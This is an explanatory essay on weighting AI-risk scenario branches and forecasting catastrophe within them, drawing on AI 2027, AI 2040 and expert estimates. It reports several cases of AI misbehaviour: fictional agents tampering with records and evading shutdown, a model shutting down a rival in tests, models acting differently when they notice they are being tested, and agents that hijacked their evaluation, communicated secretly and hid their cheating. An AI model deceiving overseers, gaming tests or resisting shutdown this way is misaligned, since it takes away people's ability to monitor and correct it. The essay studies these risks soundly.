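O contains very different futures. Research might stall for lack of data and money, governments might agree to stop, or a war might destroy Taiwan's chip factories. O can also be dangerous. In Open Frontier, a future from the Government Office for Science, AI doesn't fully automate AI research by 2030, yet rogue systems still run huge numbers of copies, gather resources and evade shutdown. And if a dangerous system arrives in 2036, the problem will only have been postponed. A forecaster who gives O most of the weight should probably divide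 it, for instance into technical limits and a deliberate halt, because those lead to different worlds after 2035.

### Testing the set

A good set of branches is mutually exclusive and exhaustive. The four branches in the example meet this standard because they are defined by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Does such a system arrive in time? If it does, is it aligned? If it is misaligned, do people recognise this before it gets wide autonomy? Each possible future has only one set of answers, which places it in exactly one branch.

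This works only if the definitions stay fixed, which is hard to ensure. One of the nine yes-or-no parameters behind the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenarios is whether the United States has a narrow lead over China. CFG defines a narrow lead as less than one year in its list of parameters, but as at least one year when explaining which combinations it discarded. Two people using the different definitions would classify many futures in opposite ways.

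The branch definitions should also let people tell afterwards which branch occurred. O is easy to check if companies are open about their systems, and D leaves an official finding. A and H are hard to tell apart. In Veld's story, the American government makes Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for a week, with access to each other's memories and records. They run hundreds of tests, some of which no human team could have designed. The results are still ambiguous to the human scientists, because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and drawn attention to anything suspicious about Elara-3. American officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned. Most Chinese experts, advised by Deep-2's predecessor, remain unsure but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is better aligned than Elara-3.

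A forecaster can reduce this problem by naming in advance who will judge the outcome, on what evidence and by what date, and by allowing "unknown" as an answer. Some bias would remain, because a hidden misaligned system will be discovered if it causes a disaster but may never be discovered if it has no opportunity to cause one. H would then look rarer and deadlier in the record than it really was.

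A split should also change the forecast. When CFG grouped its combinations, it merged variations if changing one parameter didn't alter the policy implications. It also decided that alignment mattered less in futures without automated AI research, because weaker systems would pose less danger. The four-branch example relies on a similar judgement in not splitting O by alignment, and Open Frontier is a reason to doubt that judgement.

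### How other exercises divide the future

In Veld's scenario, AIs with different goals end up striking a bargain in which Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. He argues that aligned systems benefit from telling the truth and usually from human support, while misaligned systems can do harm and act without permission. He thinks having more companies makes both kinds of systems more likely to appear, and he is unsure whether this helps overall.

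The four-branch example doesn't capture most of this. Agent-4 is the first AI in the story to outdo human AI researchers, and the government concludes that it is probably misaligned before OpenBrain lets it build a successor, so the whole world is assigned to D. That label doesn't show that a rival has an aligned system, or that a stolen copy of Agent-4 is already helping China improve its own AI. A forecast of the chance of catastrophe in D has to allow for detection coming too late and for the effects of other AI systems.

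Veld's scenario also misses some possible outcomes because it follows only one path. In a note, Veld says the bargain could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model.

The Centre for Future Generations divides the future mainly by two other questions: whether automated research speeds up progress or progress stays gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. This division highlights who holds power, how Europe fares between the United States and China, and what might start a war. Each of the five scenarios has two endings. Alignment matters a great deal in some scenarios but barely features in others. *Arms race*, for example, ends in either war or an uneasy truce, and neither ending settles whether the AIs are aligned.

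*Take-off* is the scenario closest to the four-branch example. Its two endings share the same history until early 2030 and differ mainly in a fact about the AIs that people in the story can't see. Nobody votes or makes a major decision at the split, so a forecaster weighting these endings would need much more evidence about how training shapes goals than about how committees behave.

The Government Office for Science built its five futures from six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. It gives no likelihoods and states that the futures aren't mutually exclusive, since the real one could mix them or move from one to another. That suits its purpose of helping officials test policies, but nobody could give these futures weights that sum to 1. The earlier version used the same approach, combining two extremes on each of five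 uncertainties to produce 32 futures. The team cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, which are not necessarily the most likely.

The British set is good at showing effects on jobs and on the United Kingdom's place in the world, but it ties misalignment to capability. Take-Off is the only future in which AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the only one in which the leading systems have concealed goals. The set therefore doesn't show what equally capable but aligned AI would bring. Its Security scale, one of six, combines whether AI stays under control with how much harm criminals and hostile states do with it, so a low score could mean loss of control, misuse, or both.

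The table sorts some of these futures into the four branches.

| Source | Future | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Veld's competing AIs | D, though a copy has already escaped |
| Centre for Future Generations | *Take-off*, better ending | A, if the AIs would accept correction |
| Centre for Future Generations | *Take-off*, worse ending | H |
| Centre for Future Generations | *Diplomacy*, better ending | Unclear, because automated researchers are at work before anyone can check their alignment |
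| Centre for Future Generations | *Plateau* | O, if the stall lasts until 2035 |
| Government Office for Science | Take-Off | H |
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn | O, if nobody automates AI research by 2035 |

None of the five British futures clearly belongs in A. Officials who test a policy against all five will not have tested it against a world where AI research is automated and the AI doing it is aligned.

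### Common faults

Defining a branch by its outcome makes the forecast circular. In the small two-branch tree, the illustrative headline probability of catastrophe was 23%. If the forecaster had instead defined the branches as "things go well" and "things go badly", the chance of catastrophe would be 0% in the first and 100% in the second by definition. Getting the same headline would then require weights of 77% and 23%, so the forecaster would have to know the probability of catastrophe before drawing the tree.

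A definition of "aligned" can have the same fault. If someone counts a system as aligned only when humans keep control, then a disaster caused by people misusing an obedient AI has to go in the misaligned branch, where research on training methods will do nothing to explain it.

Another mistake is to treat a human decision as a fact about the AI. A reader who calls the slowdown ending of AI 2027 "the aligned branch" will use the odds of a committee vote as the odds of alignment. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, has published two futures that avoid this confusion because they are explicitly about choices. In one, people build powerful AI tools with little ability to act on their own, and in the other they develop technology in a decentralised way that favours defence. Weights on these futures would measure what people are likely to build, not whether more independent systems would be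 aligned if someone built them anyway. Such choices can also be temporary, and one of the organisers told a reader that people mostly saw the AI tools future as an interim solution.

Whether a future falls in D or H depends partly on humans, because detection depends on how hard developers look as well as how well the AI hides. Weighing D against H therefore requires evidence about both the developers and the AI.

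The last fault is to treat two vivid stories as if they covered every possible future. On AXRP, Lifland argued that detailed stories are worth working through even if a particular one is unlikely, but readers may remember the details and forget that the story is unlikely. Suppose someone finds futures like the race ending twice as likely as futures like the slowdown ending. That ratio gives weights of 67% and 33% only if these two kinds of future cover every possibility. The right weights could just as well be 20% and 10%, with the other 70% belonging to futures that nobody has written down.

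Writing more stories helps less than it might, because writers borrow from each other. Veld was surprised by how closely his ending resembled the slowdown ending of AI 2027. He couldn't tell whether the resemblance reflected something real or his own lack of imagination, since he had taken the idea of a shared successor AI from the earlier story. New stories do sometimes raise possibilities that earlier writers hadn't thought through. Kokotajlo wrote that until he read Veld's scenario, he hadn't carefully considered what would happen if China stole Agent-4 and it joined forces with China's own misaligned AI.

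## Giving each branch a probability

A detailed scenario is a poor guide to how likely its branch is. The earlier story of ten steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full, but a reader who finds every step believable may feel that the whole story is about 80% likely.

### How detail distorts judgement

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had been deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

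Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group typically gave a probability more than three times as high. The invasion gave them a better reason for the break than the first group had thought of.

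Scenarios contain many reasons that make their events easier to believe. In AI 2027, the leak to the *New York Times* makes a vote to slow down easier to believe, but a slowdown that follows a leak can't be more likely than a slowdown for any reason.

Some later psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer, objected that people in the Linda experiment may have taken "probable" to mean something like "fitting the description". Tversky and Kahneman had already found that the wording of such questions affects the answers. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, well over half of people gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only about a quarter made that mistake. A forecaster can likewise ask in how many of 100 futures a branch would occur.

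Listing the ways something could happen also makes it seem more likely, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. For a 1994 paper on what they called support theory, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular kind of cause. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

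The effect is especially troublesome for O, the residual branch, because people tend to leave it vague. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked experienced car mechanics why a car might fail to start. The mechanics gave a 22% chance to anything other than the battery, fuel system or engine. When the researchers split this category into specific causes, such as the ignition system, mechanics gave those causes 44% in total. The mechanics must have known about ignition systems, but gave them too little weight until someone mentioned them.

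A forecaster should therefore write out what O contains before giving it a weight, and do the same for the other branches. If only O is written out, it will get too much weight instead of too little.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they depend on how the branches are drawn. With A, D, H and O at 25% each, the chance of misalignment by the end of 2035 is 50%. Merging D and H into one branch and dividing equally again would, without any new evidence, reduce that chance to 33%.

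Scenario writers can also make the opposite mistake and include too few surprises. Take Lifland's example of a wild event that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. With ten such independent events, the chance that none happens in two years is 0.97²⁴⁰, or less than 0.1%. But if a writer includes one, critics can attack that particular event as far-fetched, as Lifland pointed out on AXRP. A treaty or a war may never be the most likely development in any given month, so writers may leave it out of every story and make O too small.

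### Building the weights from three estimates

The four branches come from three yes-or-no questions, so a forecaster can build their weights from three smaller estimates. Let *a* be the chance that a developer deploys an AI able to automate AI research by the end of 2035. Let *g* be the chance that this AI is aligned, if it arrives. Let *r* be the chance that people recognise the problem in time, if it is misaligned. Then:

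A = a × g

D = a × (1 − g) × r

H = a × (1 − g) × (1 − r)

O = 1 − a

Each estimate needs different evidence. Trends in AI research are relevant to *a*, knowledge of how training shapes goals to *g*, and knowledge of developers and their monitoring tools to *r*. Of the three, *g* is probably the least understood.

The AI 2027 team's fullest attempt to give each branch a probability was a supplement, *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which sorted the goals that a model like Agent-3 might end up with into six groups. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each estimated the chance that any given group would feature prominently in the model's actual goals.

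| Goals | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the specification differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting high scores in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that tended to go with high scores, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Anything else, such as ideas from science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

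The case for expecting a model to have high scores as its goal is that whenever another goal lowers its score, training will change the model until this stops happening. Kokotajlo counters that people also learn from rewards, but few of them, apart from drug addicts, care mainly about the reward itself.

An experiment with a small neural network illustrates the next row. Researchers trained the network to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always putting the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same scores during training, so the researchers couldn't tell from the scores which goal the network had learned.

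The columns in the table add up to 260%, 250% and 250% because several goals can be prominent at once, so they can't serve as branch weights. But if a fully aligned model must have the specified or the intended goals among its prominent ones, its probability is at most the sum of the first two rows, which is 40% for Kokotajlo, 35% for Larsen and 80% for Lifland. The true probabilities could be much lower, since a model might have power as a prominent goal alongside its specified goals. However, a model with a slightly distorted version of its specification might still accept correction, and the four-branch example would count it as aligned.

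The three colleagues also thought it 80% to 90% likely that the model would have different goals in different circumstances. If they are right, testers can miss a misaligned goal by never creating the circumstances that bring it out.

Lifland said on AXRP that this supplement was the closest the team came to estimating the chance of alignment. He also sketched a numerical model of that chance, which would begin with a specific training process and the goals that could plausibly come out of it, rather than every conceivable goal. Developers would narrow these goals down by changing the training data, training out bad behaviour when they caught it, or choosing a safer but somewhat slower method. At each later step, the model would record the AI's actual goals, the test results and what the staff believed.

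Such a model could estimate both *r* and *g* because it would keep the AI's goals separate from people's beliefs about them. It would still need the missing figures for how training and testing affect those goals.

### What experts have said

With no such model, forecasters rely mostly on expert opinion, and a probability quoted without its condition or time span can badly mislead. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published a long interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded on 27 and 28 July. Four months later Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures on the risk of an AI takeover.

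| Who | Event | Condition | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | None stated | By the end of 2028 | 50% |
| Kokotajlo | AIs turn on humans | Current conditions | None stated | More likely than not |
| Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe | Governments adopt the plan in *AI 2040* | None stated | About 15% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | None stated | "Something like a coin flip" |
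| Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | The next three years | "High", with no number |

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gave the 50% chance of a takeover only for the fastest possible development, so the last two rows don't amount to an overall 50% chance within three years. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect the world to develop AI that way. He still considered the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic government policies. He also said there was no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base a number on, so any figure was somebody's subjective opinion.

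Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world, with any person who wanted to stop them as powerless as one person facing the US military. The chance of a takeover is lower than the chance of misalignment, because a misaligned AI may not try to take over and may fail if it does. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of takeover under the fastest development, and thinks that only misaligned systems take over, must therefore put the chance of misalignment under that development at 50% or more.

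That minimum applies only roughly to D and H together. In A, an aligned system could build a misaligned successor that takes over, and in O, a weaker system might take over.

Kokotajlo said that AIs are more likely than not to turn on us when comparing them with nuclear weapons, which seldom threaten the country that owns them. He was assuming that current conditions would continue, and he thought that, all things considered, people wouldn't solve alignment in time. His probability of catastrophe under the *AI 2040* plan was far lower. The two estimates are for different events, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much the plan helps.

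His median date for automated research may be the most directly useful figure. It implies that O should have a weight below 50%, but it doesn't determine how much probability lies beyond 2035. Someone who gives automated research a 50% chance by 2028 could give it 60% or 95% by 2035, depending on how likely they think a halt is.

Public warnings are a biased sample of expert opinion, because people who worry about an AI takeover are more likely to give talks about it. Combining several people's probabilities raises further problems.

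### Updating on ambiguous evidence

Evidence should change the weights according to how much more likely it is under one branch than another. Suppose someone thinks a new system is 50% likely to be aligned. The system then passes a safety test that 95% of aligned systems and 80% of misaligned ones pass. All the figures in this illustration are invented.

In 100 such futures, 50 systems would be aligned, and 47.5 of them on average would pass. The other 50 would be misaligned, and 40 would pass. That makes 87.5 passes, of which 47.5 come from aligned systems, or 54%. This rule is called Bayes' theorem, and in symbols it looks like this:

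P(aligned | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The clean result has raised the probability of alignment by only four percentage points. If just 20% of misaligned systems could pass, the same result would raise it to 83%. If instead every aligned system passed, but 80% of misaligned systems still did too, a pass would raise it only to 56%.

A developer who wants convincing evidence therefore has to find out how often misaligned systems pass the tests. One method is to train models to be misaligned on purpose and measure how often the tests catch them. But a deliberately misaligned model may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident and has had good reasons to hide it.

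Several tests are more informative than one only if a misaligned model that passes one test might fail another. Passing ten independent tests of the weaker kind would raise the probability of alignment from 50% to about 85%. But if any model deceptive enough to pass the first test also passes the other nine, those nine add no information.

Alarms work the same way. Suppose a probe for deceptive thoughts is twice as likely to raise an alarm on a misaligned system as on an aligned one. If it does, someone who thought the system 50% likely to be misaligned should now think it 67% likely. The update depends only on the ratio, so it is the same whether the alarm goes off for 40% of misaligned systems and 20% of aligned ones, or for 2% and 1%.

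The starting probability matters too. The same alarm would raise one person's probability from 10% to 18% and another's from 90% to 95%. Two members of OpenBrain's committee could therefore read the same memo, agree on how strong the evidence was, and still vote on opposite sides.

### The evidence in late 2026

The pass rates for real tests aren't known, but a forecaster can still ask which branches the results help to tell apart. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, one reason was behaviour in tests meant to bring out dangerous tendencies. In one test, several AI agents competed for resources, and the Claude model Mythos 5 shut down a rival. An aligned system should do this less often than a misaligned one,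 so this alarm favours D and H over A, but only weakly, because the testers had set up an unusually tempting situation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless argued that the company's models were "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affected all their behaviour and that nobody had noticed. It gave four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the new models were trained, and tests of the finished models. It said that each argument alone showed only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they are independent, like the ten tests.

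A model that recognises tests could undermine that independence. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models had sometimes noticed they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Anthropic admitted that this could be happening more often than its researchers could detect. If so, more misaligned systems would pass, and a clean result would do less to distinguish A from H.

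METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

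The word "low" alone is little reason to move weight towards A, because limited capability is very weak evidence about whether a system is aligned. The reassurance from limited capability may also be gone by the branch point, when the system will by definition be capable enough to automate AI research. Given the reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's methods, its clean results resemble the test that 80% of misaligned systems pass, and should barely change the balance between A and the misaligned branches.

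The review is more informative about D and H. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Weaker monitoring makes the company less likely to catch a misaligned system in time, which favours H over D. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the models themselves for the review. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents are in many respects becoming harder to monitor. This is another reason to move probability from D to H.

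Some alarms in 2026 came from real break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An aligned model that believed those instructions would also have attacked its targets, so the break-ins alone do little to distinguish A from D and H. A model's behaviour after it notices signs that its targets are real would be better evidence.

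Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A search that large would probably produce some false alarms even if the model were well aligned, so an alarm alone is weak evidence, and the forecaster should consider the number and severity of the alarms. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best explained by the configuration error rather than misaligned goals, then retracted the claim. The error explains how Claude reached real computers, but it doesn't show what Claude's goals were.

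In a more worrying case, the Hugging Face incident, AI agents at OpenAI took over the computers running their own evaluation, communicated secretly, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Christiano thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to seize full control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues there is little evidence that agents act of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

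The dispute about volition matters less than it seems to in the four-branch example, because a system counts as misaligned there if it would knowingly deceive its developers about something serious, whatever it wants in a deeper sense. If the agents knew that they were hiding their cheating, the incident shows that current training can produce misaligned systems, which favours D and H over A. The fact that people found out isn't strong evidence for D over H, since nobody would have heard about a successful cover-up.

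Evidence about the pace of research mainly affects O. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is meant to be crossed before research is actually automated, so crossing it wouldn't mean that the branch point has arrived. This evidence still makes nine more years without automated research less likely, which reduces the weight of O, but it doesn't indicate whether the systems that arrive will be aligned.

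### Weights for the example

None of this evidence determines a set of weights, and the ones in the running example are invented for illustration. The example assumes a 70% chance that, by the end of 2035, a developer deploys an AI able to automate AI research. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that the AI is aligned. If it is misaligned, there is a four-in-seven chance that people recognise the problem in time.

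| Branch | Calculation | Illustrative weight |
|---|---|---|
| A (aligned) | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 |
| D (detected) | 0.7 × 0.5 × 4/7 | 0.20 |
| H (hidden) | 0.7 × 0.5 × 3/7 | 0.15 |
| O (other) | 1 − 0.7 | 0.30 |

Keeping the three estimates separate makes the weights easier to revise. A forecaster who decided that monitoring was half as likely to succeed would change four in seven to two in seven. D would fall to 0.10 and H would rise to 0.25, while A and O would stay the same.

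It also shows that a clean test result can raise the probability of hidden misalignment as well as that of alignment. Suppose the system has arrived, which rules out O and leaves A at 50%, D at 29% and H at 21%. It then passes a test that 95% of aligned and 80% of misaligned systems pass. The 80% is an average across D and H. Systems in H are probably better at passing, so suppose 96% of them pass, compared with 68% of those in D. After the pass, A rises to 54%, D falls to 22% and H rises to almost 24%. The running example uses the weights in the table, which describe the forecaster's view before any such test.

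## Forecasting what happens inside each branch

To make a conditional forecast, a forecaster supposes that the branch is real, works out what else would then probably be true, and then estimates the chance of the outcome. People often skip the second step and picture today's world with a single fact changed, although if that fact were true, many other things would probably be different too.

### Supposing that a branch is real

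In H, the branch with hidden misalignment, the AI is probably unusually deceptive or its developer is in a hurry, and quite possibly both. The warning signs were probably few or easy to explain away, so governments have had little reason to prepare. A forecaster who assumes average developers and governments will underestimate the risk in H.

In D, people found enough evidence for an official finding of misalignment. The AI was therefore probably worse at hiding its goals than one in H, or its developer looked harder. Either would make a repair more likely to work, so D should be safer than H for reasons beyond the finding itself.

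Political forecasts need the same treatment. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are poor at predicting what will be feasible once AI has transformed things. Someone forecasting the results of an American–Chinese agreement on AI has to consider what kind of politicians would sign it.

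In *AI 2040*, the two governments take superintelligence seriously enough to make a deal, but private companies still build the AI. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario doubted that a government with such beliefs would leave the technology in private hands. If the reader is right, a forecast of what follows the deal should give a good deal of weight to the possibility that AI companies are nationalised.

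### The example's conditional forecasts

The running example's conditional forecasts, given below, are illustrative, like its weights. Catastrophe still means permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The outcome also needs a deadline, so the example counts only catastrophes that happen by the end of 2035, the date that separates O from the other branches.

| Branch | Illustrative chance of catastrophe | Main ways it could happen |
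|---|---|---|
| A (aligned) | 0.05 | Misuse, war, or a misaligned successor |
| D (detected) | 0.20 | The developer presses on, or the repair fails |
| H (hidden) | 0.70 | The AI gains power before anyone notices |
| O (other) | 0.01 | Weaker AI causes or helps to cause a disaster |

Several dangers remain in branch A, because alignment directly addresses only loss of control, one of Kokotajlo's five biggest worries about superintelligence. The other four are concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists or criminals. He expects defenders with better AI to cope with most misuse, but biological weapons may be an exception, because one effective pathogen could be very hard to stop.

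An aligned AI may also fail to align the next one. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which people play presidents, company leaders and the AIs themselves. In one game, AIs at several companies said openly that they didn't think they could align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

Some terrible outcomes in A don't count as catastrophes here because humans remain in control. Kokotajlo recalled another game in which the AIs were aligned and the American president became a dictator, then divided the world with Xi Jinping. A forecaster who wants to include dictatorship has to define the outcome more broadly, and the figure for A might then be several times higher.

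The 0.20 for D depends on what people do after they recognise the problem. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the developer stops and attempts a repair, and a 25% chance that it continues. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second, the overall risk is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.20. The numbers are illustrative, but writing them out shows which estimates someone might dispute.

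Kokotajlo thinks repairs would probably take more than a year in total, because developers may have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence. He described some of the work as ordinary science, such as removing training tasks that an AI can complete only by cheating, or redesigning a model so that people can read more of its reasoning.

His colleagues' views differ widely. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports their estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover if the leading company slows down by only a few months. Kokotajlo and Larsen put it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20%. This scenario differs from D because people in it may not have established that the AI is misaligned, but 0.20 still seems towards the hopeful end.

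H gets 0.70 rather than something closer to 1 because a misaligned AI may seek little power, or people may discover the problem later and still have time to act, though they might not have long. In the version of *AI 2040* where companies race at full speed, AI software research accelerates from 5 to 10,000 times today's pace in about a year.

O gets only 0.01 because, in that branch, AI that can automate AI research doesn't arrive before the deadline. A later deadline would raise all four figures, and probably O's by the largest factor. For someone who expects O to mean a delay of a year or two, 0.01 is misleadingly low as a guide to the long run.

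### Learning of a slowdown and causing one

Conditional forecasts describe what to expect after learning that something has happened. They can be badly wrong about what would follow if somebody made it happen.

Suppose that AI systems give clear warning signs in 40% of possible worlds, for example by trying to escape from their developers' computers. Developers slow down in 75% of the worlds with warnings and 25% of the worlds without. The AI is more dangerous in the worlds with warnings, where the risk of catastrophe is 40% if developers slow down and 60% if they don't. In the other worlds, the risk is 5% if they slow down and 10% if they don't. These numbers are invented. Across 2,000 worlds, they give the following totals.

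| Kind of world | Worlds | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, slowdown | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Warnings, no slowdown | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| No warnings, slowdown | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| No warnings, no slowdown | 900 | 10% | 90 |

Developers slow down in 900 of these worlds, and 255 of those (28%) end in catastrophe. They don't slow down in the other 1,100, and 210 of those (19%) end in catastrophe. Someone who saw only the two percentages might conclude that slowing down is dangerous.

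Slowing down lowers the risk whether or not there are warnings. The worlds with a slowdown do worse overall because two thirds of them had warnings, compared with 18% of the worlds without a slowdown. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home because they are sicker to begin with.

To find the effect of slowing down, the forecaster has to change what developers do while leaving the share of worlds with warnings at 40%. If somebody imposed a slowdown on all 2,000 worlds, 320 of the 800 with warnings and 60 of the 1,200 without would end in catastrophe. That makes 380, or 19%. If somebody prevented every slowdown, the totals would be 480 and 120, or 30% altogether. Imposing a slowdown everywhere therefore lowers the risk by 11 percentage points compared with having none. (It is a coincidence that 19% appears in both comparisons.)

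In symbols, with S for a slowdown and W for warnings, the two calculations are:

P(C | S) = P(W | S) × P(C | S, W) + P(no W | S) × P(C | S, no W)

P(C | S) = 2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.28

P(C | do(S)) = P(W) × P(C | S, W) + P(no W) × P(C | S, no W)

P(C | do(S)) = 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.19

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced "do" to mark a condition that somebody brings about. Both calculations use the same risks and differ only in the weight on warnings, which falls from two thirds to 40%.

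Each figure is right for some purpose. An insurer who knows only that developers have slowed down should expect a 28% risk. A government that must choose one policy in advance should compare 19% with 30%. If it can wait to see whether there are warnings, it should compare 40% with 60% if there are, and 5% with 10% if there are not.

The calculation assumes that warnings are the only thing affecting both the decision and the danger, and that a forced slowdown works as well as a voluntary one. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. For instance, careful developers may be both more likely to slow down and better at alignment, which would make slowing down look more effective than it is. This is the opposite of the error in the example.

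Something similar to the invented case has happened in the war games. Kokotajlo said that about four of the last hundred or so games reached the same position, in which most countries had agreed to shut down AI development and rebuild it slowly, while a rogue AI moved between laptops to avoid the police. The countries made the agreement because of the rogue AI, so someone who knew only about the agreement would have had reason to suspect that there was a rogue AI.

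The distinction also matters for moving probability between branches. In the running example, the chance of catastrophe is 70% in H and 20% in D. If better detection tools moved some worlds from H to D, the risk in those worlds might fall only to 40% or 50%, rather than 20%, because they would have more deceptive AIs or more hurried developers than is usual in D.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* both recommends a policy and predicts its effects, so readers need to ask whether a forecast is about observing the policy or adopting it. In the scenario, a newly elected American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, and China accepts. Inspectors from each country check the other's data centres, and all new AI training stops while engineers install monitoring equipment.

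Research resumes in 2030 under four principles, which are to buy time, publish almost all AI research, spread AI among many companies and countries, and keep progress reversible. Reversibility means that if the deal collapses, the two countries can destroy the computing power built since the agreement. Development pauses again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and these AIs spend years on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

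According to the summary that 80,000 Hours published with its interview, the authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Hamamoto reports a lower range of 3–15% for the plan happening, from a supplement in which Lifland compares the options. Part of the difference may be that the first estimate includes outcomes similar to the plan. In a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed changing his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

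The supplement gives conditional forecasts for one outcome, misaligned AI taking over. Each assumes that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. In the table, the chance of takeover is 100% minus Lifland's median chance of avoiding it, and the last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | What it involves | Chance of takeover | Chance of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|
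| A | A verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotaging China's AI to gain time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slowing down through domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Racing at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. He gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover and a 42% chance of leading to a great future. That leaves about a 30% chance that AI doesn't take over but the future still isn't great.

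Kokotajlo's 15% is below the 19–30% range that individual authors give in the supplement for the chance of takeover under Plan A. He may have meant a narrower outcome, since some takeovers might leave most people alive. Or he may have assumed a narrower condition, since governments can attempt a plan and fail to carry it out. Greenblatt (2025), who later helped write *AI 2040*, had put the risk of takeover at 7% under an earlier Plan A, which also relied on international cooperation.

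### Observing Plan A or adopting it

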